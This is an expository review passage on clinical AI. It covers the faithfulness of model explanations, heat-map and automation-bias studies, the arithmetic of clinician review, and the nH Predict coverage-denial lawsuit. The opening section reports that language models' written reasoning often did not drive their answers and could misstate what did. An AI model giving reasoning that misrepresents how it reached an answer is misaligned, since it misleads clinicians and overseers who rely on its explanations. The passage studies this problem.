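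Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited clinical details in questions from four medical benchmarks, for example changing "acute" to "chronic" or "reports fever" to "does not report fever". When one edited question asked which drug prevents chronic mountain sickness, a model wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer as before the edit. Across 11 models whose reasoning the team could examine, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor, by the team's measure, the reasoning.

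Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the answer often did not need to change. The reasoning usually did not mention the new detail, which is a concern, although a model could have taken it into account without stating it. Two other tests do not depend on whether the reasoning mentions a detail. In one, deleting, reordering or altering the written steps left the models' accuracy almost unchanged. In the other, median accuracy in nine models was about the same with written reasoning as without it.

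Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it did not drive the final answer. This is a weaker criticism than saying that the reasoning misdescribes what drove the answer, and decorative reasoning may still help a reader check an answer. The 72.9% figure covers only the 11 small models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. It does not cover the three commercial models the team also tested, because the team did not store their reasoning, or larger systems released since.

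A correct answer does not guarantee that a model's explanation faithfully reflects how it reached that answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that correct clinical answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. One possible reason is that a model can answer an easy question directly, without using the reasoning in its explanation. A doctor who trusts a model's reasoning because its earlier answers were right could therefore be mistaken.

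*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that testing whether an explanation is faithful requires interventions, since even a complete and correct explanation may have played no part in the answer. It also notes that medicine lacks such tests for free-text answers and for care over time. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), which studies models that read medical images, warns that these interventions can mislead, because a model given edited reasoning may change its answer simply to follow the inserted text. The test would then overstate how much the reasoning normally influences the answer.

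### Rudin's case for interpretable models

To avoid these problems, Rudin proposes using models that people can read for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that an explanation cannot be fully faithful to an opaque model, because if it reproduced the whole calculation, it would itself be an interpretable model and nobody would need the original. If a simple explanation model agrees with the opaque one in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a doctor does not know which patients those are.

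An explanation model can also match an opaque model's predictions while misstating how that model reached them. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, an opaque model might predict reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she used, so an explanation model could make the same predictions from race and report that someone was high-risk because he was Black, even though the opaque model did not use race.

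Her second claim is that hospitals would often lose little accuracy by switching. She disputes that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, especially when the inputs already have clear meanings, as laboratory results do. Reading a model can even make it more accurate, because people notice errors in the data and fix them. Developers can build readability into training by asking the computer to minimise:

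share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

If size is measured by the number of rules, for example, a λ of 0.01 means the computer adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best model of this kind can require heavy computation and medical expertise, but Rudin thinks using a flawed model on patients is worse.

She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A milder version would require developers of opaque models to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. She concedes that companies have a reason to resist, since they would struggle to charge per prediction for a model that consists of three published rules.

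Epic's second sepsis model predicts better than the more readable first version, but hospitals also tuned the second model on their own patients. It is therefore not a clear counterexample, because the comparison does not show how well a readable model would have predicted with the same tuning. Following Rudin's milder proposal would have shown this.

Her argument is weaker for scans. She suggests that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, and *MedicalPatchNet* is a recent attempt to do this for chest X-rays. It classifies patches of the image separately and averages the results, so a reader can see exactly how much each patch contributed. Its AUC across all 14 findings was 0.902, against 0.911 for a conventional network. But its average sensitivity was 76%, compared with 80%, so it missed more disease at the thresholds used. A deep network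 still classifies each patch, so the reader cannot see why it flagged a particular patch.

### Jabbour's test of heat maps on clinicians

Explanations are meant to help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 JAMA study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

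Each clinician assessed nine written cases about patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Every case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each case, the clinician judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition). The first two cases had no AI input and provided the baseline. The next six came with AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. The last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

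The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its explanations were heat maps that highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density. The researchers meant the fault to be obvious, since the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the patient's illness.

| AI prediction | Explanation | Change from 73% baseline (percentage points) | Resulting accuracy |
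|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | None | +2.9 | about 76% |
| Standard model | Heat map | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased model | None | −11.3 | about 62% |
| Biased model | Heat map | −9.1 | about 64% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, far more than the standard model raised it. Heat maps recovered only 2.2 of those points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Without explanations, most of the loss was in specificity, because clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. In a real hospital, a wrongly diagnosed patient might receive unnecessary treatment while the actual cause of the respiratory failure went untreated.

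The study used an online survey, so the clinicians had no patient to examine and nothing at stake. They were also younger than average. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased against certain groups of patients. Training might therefore improve the result. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. To catch this fault, participants had to notice that the colour was on the bones and infer that the model was responding to age.

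Other studies have found mixed results on whether heat maps help even when the model is good. The systematic review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, by contrast, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% and read about 25% faster with heat maps. But they always saw the heat maps on their second reading of the same 912 images, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity.

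### Explanations for doctors and for auditors

Two papers from 2021 argued against relying on after-the-fact explanations in individual patients' care. In one, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam pointed out that the doctor still has to decide what the coloured area of a heat map means. People tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have considered important there. Afolabi and colleagues cite the paper for a related danger, that such methods make a model seem to reason like a human when it is relying on a crude shortcut.

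Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that the explanation is a rationale another algorithm produces afterwards, and that it gives doctors only a substitute for understanding. They also warned that similar patients may receive different explanations. They advised regulators to focus on whether a system is safe and effective, with clinical trials where appropriate, and not to insist on explanations. Ghassemi and colleagues also favoured thorough validation. Both teams worried that explanations are unstable, and this remains a problem according to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review.

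The strongest evidence for explanations comes from auditing and debugging. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that treats a priest's visit as a predictor. The visit may well be associated with death, but it gives no early warning because staff already know by then that the patient is dying. They also cite work by DeGrave and colleagues on models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but relied on shortcuts in the images. Even Rudin accepts that explanations can expose such faults. She describes a network that picked up the word "portable" on X-rays, a label for the type of machine, and says an explainable model would have made the problem impossible to miss.

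Ghassemi and colleagues also accept this use, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. An auditor can look at hundreds of heat maps, notice that many highlight the corner with the word "portable", cover that word in the images and check whether the scores change. The auditor needs the heat maps only for ideas about what to test. A doctor with one patient and one heat map usually cannot run that experiment, but still has to decide whether to believe the output.

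The defence has limits. Adebayo and colleagues stress that a heat map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one is no use for debugging either. An auditor should therefore run Adebayo and colleagues' tests before relying on a method. Some authors also want doctors to have more than audits alone would provide. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* calls the current approaches "somewhat unsatisfactory" but maintains that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output. Developers who want to offer this would have to test their explanations on clinicians, including in cases where the model is wrong.

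## Whether a clinician's review catches the system's errors

Doctors who cannot tell from an explanation whether a model is wrong need another way to check it. This requires the information, skill, time and authority needed for any meaningful oversight. They also need to form their own judgment before seeing the model's answer, because otherwise they have nothing to compare it with.

### How the conditions fail

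In *Automation complacency* (2025), Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues describe software that recommends when patients can go home but does not show which data it used. A nurse may know that a patient who can barely walk lives up several flights of stairs, but be unable to tell whether the software took the stairs into account. They argue that if nobody could check the basis of a recommendation in the time a clinician has, the tool has replaced the clinician's decision, even if the vendor sells it as "decision support".

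A junior doctor may not yet have the skill to spot an error, and a senior one may lose that skill through disuse. Some faults are also invisible to experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how well a model performs across a population. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model without noticing how many cases it missed.

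Reviewers are short of time almost everywhere. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A doctor with a long queue of alerts is in much the same position, although the participants were not clinicians. The paper also cites an account by Sterz and colleagues in which a reviewer must want to do the job properly, and tedious checking weakens that motivation.

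Doctors usually have the authority to reject a single output, but not to change the threshold, correct the data or switch the system off. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) ran simulated consultations in which clinicians used several kinds of decision support, with actors as patients. Both the clinicians and the actors expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. The paper warns that a clinician used as a final checkpoint can become a "liability sink", taking the blame for other people's decisions. A reviewer who works for an insurer may also face financial pressure.

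Of the conditions for an effective review, the doctor's independent first judgment is probably the easiest to lose. Many systems display their answer as soon as the doctor opens the case, and a radiologist who has seen a box around part of a scan can't look at the scan as if the box weren't there.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer catches and corrects a share c of those errors, but wrongly overturns a share w of the correct outputs. The share of decisions that are still wrong after review is:

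error left = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. In 1,000 cases with e = 5%, c = 40% and w = 2%, the system makes 50 errors, of which the reviewer corrects 20 and misses 30. The reviewer also overturns 19 of the 950 correct outputs. That leaves 49 wrong decisions (4.9%), one fewer than without review.

| System's errors (e) | Errors caught (c) | Correct outputs overturned (w) | Error left |
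|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 80% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 40% | 2% | 2.6% |

A clinician's review reduces the total number of errors only if the clinician corrects more errors than they introduce by changing correct outputs. For example, a system that is wrong 5% of the time makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 40% of those errors removes 20, so review reduces the total only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than 20 of the 950 correct outputs, or about 2.1%.

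In the last row of the table, the same reviewer checks a better system. Per 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 4 errors and adds about 20, so review more than doubles the error rate. As a system improves, either its reviewers have to become more reluctant to overrule it or the hospital has to send them only the doubtful cases.

When a system is often wrong, review can remove many more errors than it adds. In the invented sepsis example, 95 of 140 alerts were false. A reviewer who catches 40% of the false alerts (c) and wrongly dismisses 2% of the true ones (w) would dismiss 38 false alerts and about one true one. The share of the 140 alerts that lead to a wrong decision would fall from 68% to 41%.

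The formula counts all errors equally, although hospitals consider some more serious than others. Catching one brain haemorrhage may justify several unnecessary repeat scans, so a hospital could reasonably keep a review that removes the most dangerous errors even if the total number of errors stays the same.

### How often clinicians catch a wrong output

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. For each, the supposed AI suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the other 40 incorrect.

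| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is roughly c, and w is 100% minus the middle column. Inexperienced readers therefore corrected about one in five wrong suggestions and replaced about one in five right suggestions with a wrong answer. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, the formula gives an error rate of 38% for the inexperienced readers and 29% for the very experienced ones, compared with 30% for accepting every suggestion.

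These figures shouldn't be applied to real clinics. Sánchez notes that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems now in use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Radiologists also disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories, so many of the "errors" may have been small. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these results with the same radiologists' readings without AI. Harder images could therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the gap is so large.

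In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) each interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small, and its test set contained an unusually high number of AI errors. But it suggests that a missing alert can mislead a reviewer as badly as a false one, because an unmarked image looks as if the AI has already cleared it.

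Experience gives clinicians some protection against the system's errors, though studies differ on how much. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025) had nine readers assess brain scans for bulging arteries. When the software falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of those scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% when they read without it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without the software. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, so very experienced readers may be less immune than these figures suggest.

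Written advice can also mislead doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups of 22. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received the recommendations unaltered. The other received a version in which the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases.

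Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because half of the second group's advice was sound, the loss on the three flawed cases was probably about twice that. Flawed advice lowered scores substantially even though all the physicians had received 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

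Part of this is a general tendency to follow advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians did about equally badly whether they believed the same wrong advice came from an AI system or from a human expert. Clinicians may also not notice when AI misleads them. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which AI's misleading effect was associated with nearly half of the errors clinicians made while using it, yet all the clinicians interviewed denied that it had misled them. A hospital therefore can't estimate c by asking its doctors how carefully they check. It also can't assume that an explanation will raise c, since heat maps barely helped the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

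### Good advice that clinicians reject

Reviewers can also trust a system too little, which raises w. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a 2026 conference report, summarises a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. On one measure the AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its output did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave its advice less weight than it deserved, which the report calls automation neglect. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reluctance to follow algorithms appears in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice in the medical literature and is strongest among experts. Experts may therefore be the most likely to overturn a system's correct answers, even though they are also the best able to catch its errors.

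A trial by Goh and colleagues found a similar loss in diagnosis. Sánchez reports that 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers proposed that some physicians prompted the model badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation.

*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 250 physicians wrote treatment strategies for difficult cases. Each strategy was scored from 0 to 100 on how fully it covered the requirements that experts had listed in advance for that case. The physicians averaged 53 alone and 66 with the system's help, but the system's own strategies scored 19 points higher than those the physicians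 wrote with its help. The score doesn't measure what happens to patients, and a busy doctor may leave out a sensible precaution that software would always write down. Several of the authors also work for the system's developer.

### Whether the team does better than either alone

These studies address two different questions. A hospital considering buying a tool wants to know whether doctors do better with it than without it, but someone who relies on doctors as a safeguard needs to know whether the doctor and the system together do better than the system alone.

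Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, pooled data from 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance. A Hindustan Times opinion article, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, gives figures for an analysis of 52 studies, apparently the same one. In that analysis, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse.

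Results for cancer imaging are similar but less certain. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combined 23 studies. With AI, clinicians' sensitivity rose from 66% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%, but the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. In the much larger MASAI trial of Swedish breast screening, screening with AI support detected more cancers.

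*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis that bears on the second question, in which Vaccaro and colleagues covered more than a hundred experiments, most of them not about medicine. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. As the formula predicts, teams gained when the people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system will find few of its errors and overturn many of its correct answers, unless they can tell which cases they are better at.

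Researchers often don't collect the figures needed to check whether clinicians catch an AI system's errors in a clinic. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found 67 studies of diagnosis that compared clinicians with and without AI. Only 36 of those also reported how the AI performed alone. The other 31 can show whether the AI helped clinicians, but not whether a clinician's involvement made it safer than using the AI alone.

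### A Kenyan trial in which the AI checks the clinician

At Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, software checks the clinician's work, a reversal of the usual roles. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during the visit and flag possible problems with the diagnosis or treatment. The clinician has to form a view before the tool can check it. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri, who sees patients on her own, much as a nurse practitioner does. She heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits the tool and says that on any other day "that child would have just gone home".

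*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool in 16 clinics. Between April and July 2025, 52 clinical officers worked with it and 51 without it, and together they saw 9,691 patients. According to epocrates, experts who did not know which group a clinician was in judged the AI group's notes more complete, its diagnoses more appropriate and its treatment plans sounder.

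Patients did not measurably benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, and the difference was not significant. Only about 200 patients had a treatment failure, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Many primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician decides. Improvements in clinicians' recorded decisions are weaker evidence of benefit than improvements in patients' outcomes, and most experiments on clinicians and AI measure only the decisions.

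Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged more than 90% safe and appropriate, which leaves fewer than 100 that the clinician might have needed to question. The published results do not include how often clinicians rejected the unsafe or inappropriate alerts.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who catches errors well today may get worse at it after years of working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this decline in four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced software to find polyps during colonoscopy. They measured how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in procedures done without the software. Sánchez reports the results.

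In the three months before the centres introduced the software, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The way centres chose whom to examine without the software may also have differed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may instead have come to rely on the software and become less attentive, which better habits could reverse. Sánchez found no other direct study of the question.

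Detection usually rises when the software is switched on. In a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI assistance and 40.4% without it. A hospital that always has a working, accurate system might accept some loss of unaided skill in return. But the doctor is supposed to catch what the system misses, and that depends on the skill that may be declining. If c fell from 40% to 30% in the earlier example, with e at 5% and w at 2%, the error left would rise from 4.9% to 5.4%, which is more than the 5% left with no review.

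### The case that review is symbolic

In 2022 Ben Green argued that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee those algorithms. Wilson and colleagues quote his conclusion that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. An agency can answer criticism of a bad system by pointing to the person who approves its decisions. Wilson and colleagues call this practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

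In *Who's really in the loop?*, a *Lancet* Viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) describe human review in healthcare as "symbolic reassurance". They argue that clinicians lack the time and institutional freedom to question outputs properly, especially in poorer countries, where one clinician may see very many patients. They also argue that a single reviewer is badly placed to detect unfairness. A doctor who sees one patient with a slightly low score cannot know that the system gives low scores to everyone in that patient's group. The cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied supports this point, because doctors' involvement did little to correct it.

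The evidence on automation bias supports much of Green's argument, but not its strongest version, that human review is symbolic. Review is symbolic when the reviewer overturns right and wrong outputs at the same rate, because the decision to overturn is then unrelated to whether the output was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study came close to this. The very experienced ones did not, because they corrected 45.5% of wrong suggestions and rejected only about 18% of right ones. The errors they corrected slightly outnumbered the right suggestions they rejected. Green was also writing about government agencies, where the reviewer may have no more information than the algorithm, whereas a doctor can examine the patient.

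Abulibdeh and colleagues want institutions to take on more of the liability and communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems. Those changes would address faults that no individual reviewer can see, but would not by themselves help a radiologist who is shown a wrong suggestion.

### Designing a review that catches more

One proposal is to make clinicians record their own judgment before they see the AI's, which is meant to make a wrong answer less likely to sway them. The direct evidence is not encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly varied whether clinicians saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 9.9 points higher than clinicians using conventional resources, and those who saw it second scored 6.8 points higher, but the difference between the two orders was not significant. Liu and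 colleagues found a greater benefit when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together.

Both results are about average performance. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes clinicians follow it more closely, including automation bias, will raise their average score. The argument for having clinicians judge before they see the AI's output depends on what happens when the AI is wrong, and a trial would have to report those cases separately to settle the question. In the meantime, recording a first judgment also lets a hospital count how often doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the output.

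Showing physicians the model's uncertainty has better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations available. As in Qazi and colleagues' trial, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The ratings came from three other language models, which may detect a planted error more easily than a mistake that all such models tend to make. In ordinary use, a shared mistake could therefore get a green rating, even though the doctor most needs to catch it.

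According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch has also suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability may make reviewers more careful, but it is fair only if they have the time and information to do better. Otherwise it makes them the liability sink that Lawton and colleagues describe.

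A hospital could measure how often reviewers catch AI errors by adding test cases to their work, such as old scans with a known diagnosis and a deliberately wrong AI output. None of the studies described here used this method in routine care. Sánchez proposes two related checks, monitoring how often clinicians override AI and auditing how well they perform without it, and says both need testing first.

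The override rate is easy to collect but can mislead. Suppose 5% of the system's outputs are wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of those errors but also wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs. This reviewer overrides 3.9% of all outputs and leaves an error rate of 4.9%. A reviewer who overrides 3.9% of outputs at random would leave an error rate of 8.5%. A hospital could tell the two apart by seeding the workload with enough test cases whose correct answers are known. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. If the reviewer catches 40 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 30% to 50%. The hospital would also need seeded cases with correct outputs to measure wrongful overrides, and a way to keep test results out of real patients' records.

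This takes time, so a hospital would have to limit each reviewer's caseload. A doctor needs about an hour and a half to review the 140 sepsis alerts at 40 seconds each, and nearly 12 hours at five minutes each. The hospital can hire more reviewers, raise the alert threshold and miss more cases, or review only some of the outputs. Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and giving clinicians the rest, with AI advice only when the clinician is unsure. His team found that advice helped most when the clinician was uncertain and the AI's confidence was high, and that it did harm when the AI's confidence was low. His proposal would give doctors more time for difficult cases, but the hospital would still have to send them a random sample of the cases the AI read alone, without showing them its answers first, to find its high-confidence mistakes.

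## Insurers' algorithms and nominal human review

The doctors in the experiments on automation bias had nothing to gain from one answer over another, but a clinician who reviews an insurer's coverage decisions works for a company that saves money by denying coverage. Insurers' contracts and several laws require a clinician to make or sign each denial. Even a genuine signature may not affect the decision if software has already determined when the case comes up for review and managers penalize clinicians who disagree.

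The best-documented dispute is over nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020 and was renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The company works for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US government's insurance mainly for people over 65. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that 95% of members are in plans that require prior approval for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. Such a stay cost an average of $16,000 in traditional Medicare in 2023.

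### How nH Predict works

nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million earlier ones. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth describe its inputs as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, as Payerchin (2023) reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*. The main output in dispute is an expected length of stay. In a court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company lists others, including the patient's likely progress, the chance of a return to hospital and the help needed at home.

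Medicare coverage depends instead on whether, among other things, the patient needs skilled care every day and can in practice get it only in a skilled nursing facility. If similar patients stayed 17 days on average, some may have stayed much longer, and the average doesn't show whether this patient will need to as well. Some of the earlier stays may also have ended because an insurer stopped paying, in which case the prediction reflects those decisions.

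UnitedHealth Group describes a process in which about 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, handle stays in progress. They use nH Predict to help set the date of the next review, although their own clinical judgment is supposed to determine the schedule. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, known as medical directors. Only these physicians can deny care, and the company maintains that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

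The plaintiffs allege that managers told employees not to deviate from the predictions, according to *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. Staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgment. If it applied to the average of a coordinator's caseload, the coordinator had to offset extra days for one patient by shortening other patients' stays.

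The company's account and the reported target are compatible. Suppose nH Predict projects 17 days for one patient and 30 for another who is equally ill. The coordinator reviews the first patient on day 17. Approving more days would count against her target, so she refers the case to a physician, who denies it without seeing the projection. The second patient's case doesn't reach a physician until day 30. The physician can truthfully say that he did not use the algorithm, but its projections still determined which patient risked losing cover on day 17.

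The first patient's safeguard is a physician who checks whether he still needs daily skilled care and has the time and freedom to say so. If such a physician does the review, doing it early adds little more than paperwork. The dispute therefore depends on what the physicians and coordinators did, so a description of the software cannot settle it.

### What the patient sees

The patient learns of the decision from a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which the nursing facility normally delivers at least two days before cover ends. A second document explains the decision in detail, but UnitedHealth Group notes that a member receives it only after appealing. Patients therefore have to decide whether to appeal before they have seen the full reasons for the denial, often while they are ill.

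Payerchin describes the two men whose estates brought the case. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. An orthopaedic doctor ordered intensive physical therapy, but in July UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, ended his cover, saying he could safely go home. He lost several appeals. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Dale Tetzloff, 74, had a stroke, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after 20. His wife appealed and won, but that did not prevent the insurer from denying cover again after 40 days.

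### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The estates sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses UnitedHealth of using AI "in place of real medical professionals". The company replied that the tool is a guide for families and care providers, that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and that the suit has no merit. An amended complaint from April 2024 has eight plaintiffs. *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) makes similar claims against Humana, another large insurer, in a Kentucky suit over the same tool.

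In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court can examine whether the company kept that promise, but not whether Medicare entitled a given patient to more days of care. The lawsuit therefore tests whether human review took place, and a win for the plaintiffs would not establish that any particular denial was medically wrong.

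The company then fought over what documents it had to hand over. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which a magistrate judge issued on 9 March, gave the plaintiffs a large part of what they wanted:

| The company must produce | The company may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians | The tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
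| Names of the people who developed it | Documents on whether it complies with accepted medical standards |
| Records of its review by the company's internal AI Review Board | Records about types of facility where the company does not use it |
| Savings that the company projected when it bought naviHealth | General figures on revenue and profit |
| Evaluation, pay and disciplinary records of coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |

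Without the rules and source code, the plaintiffs may never learn why the tool projected 17 days for a patient. They can still find out what happened to a coordinator who ignored the projection, which matters more to a claim about who made the decision.

The magistrate judge did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, leaving that argument for later. She cited a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is weak evidence about the algorithm itself, because UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time.

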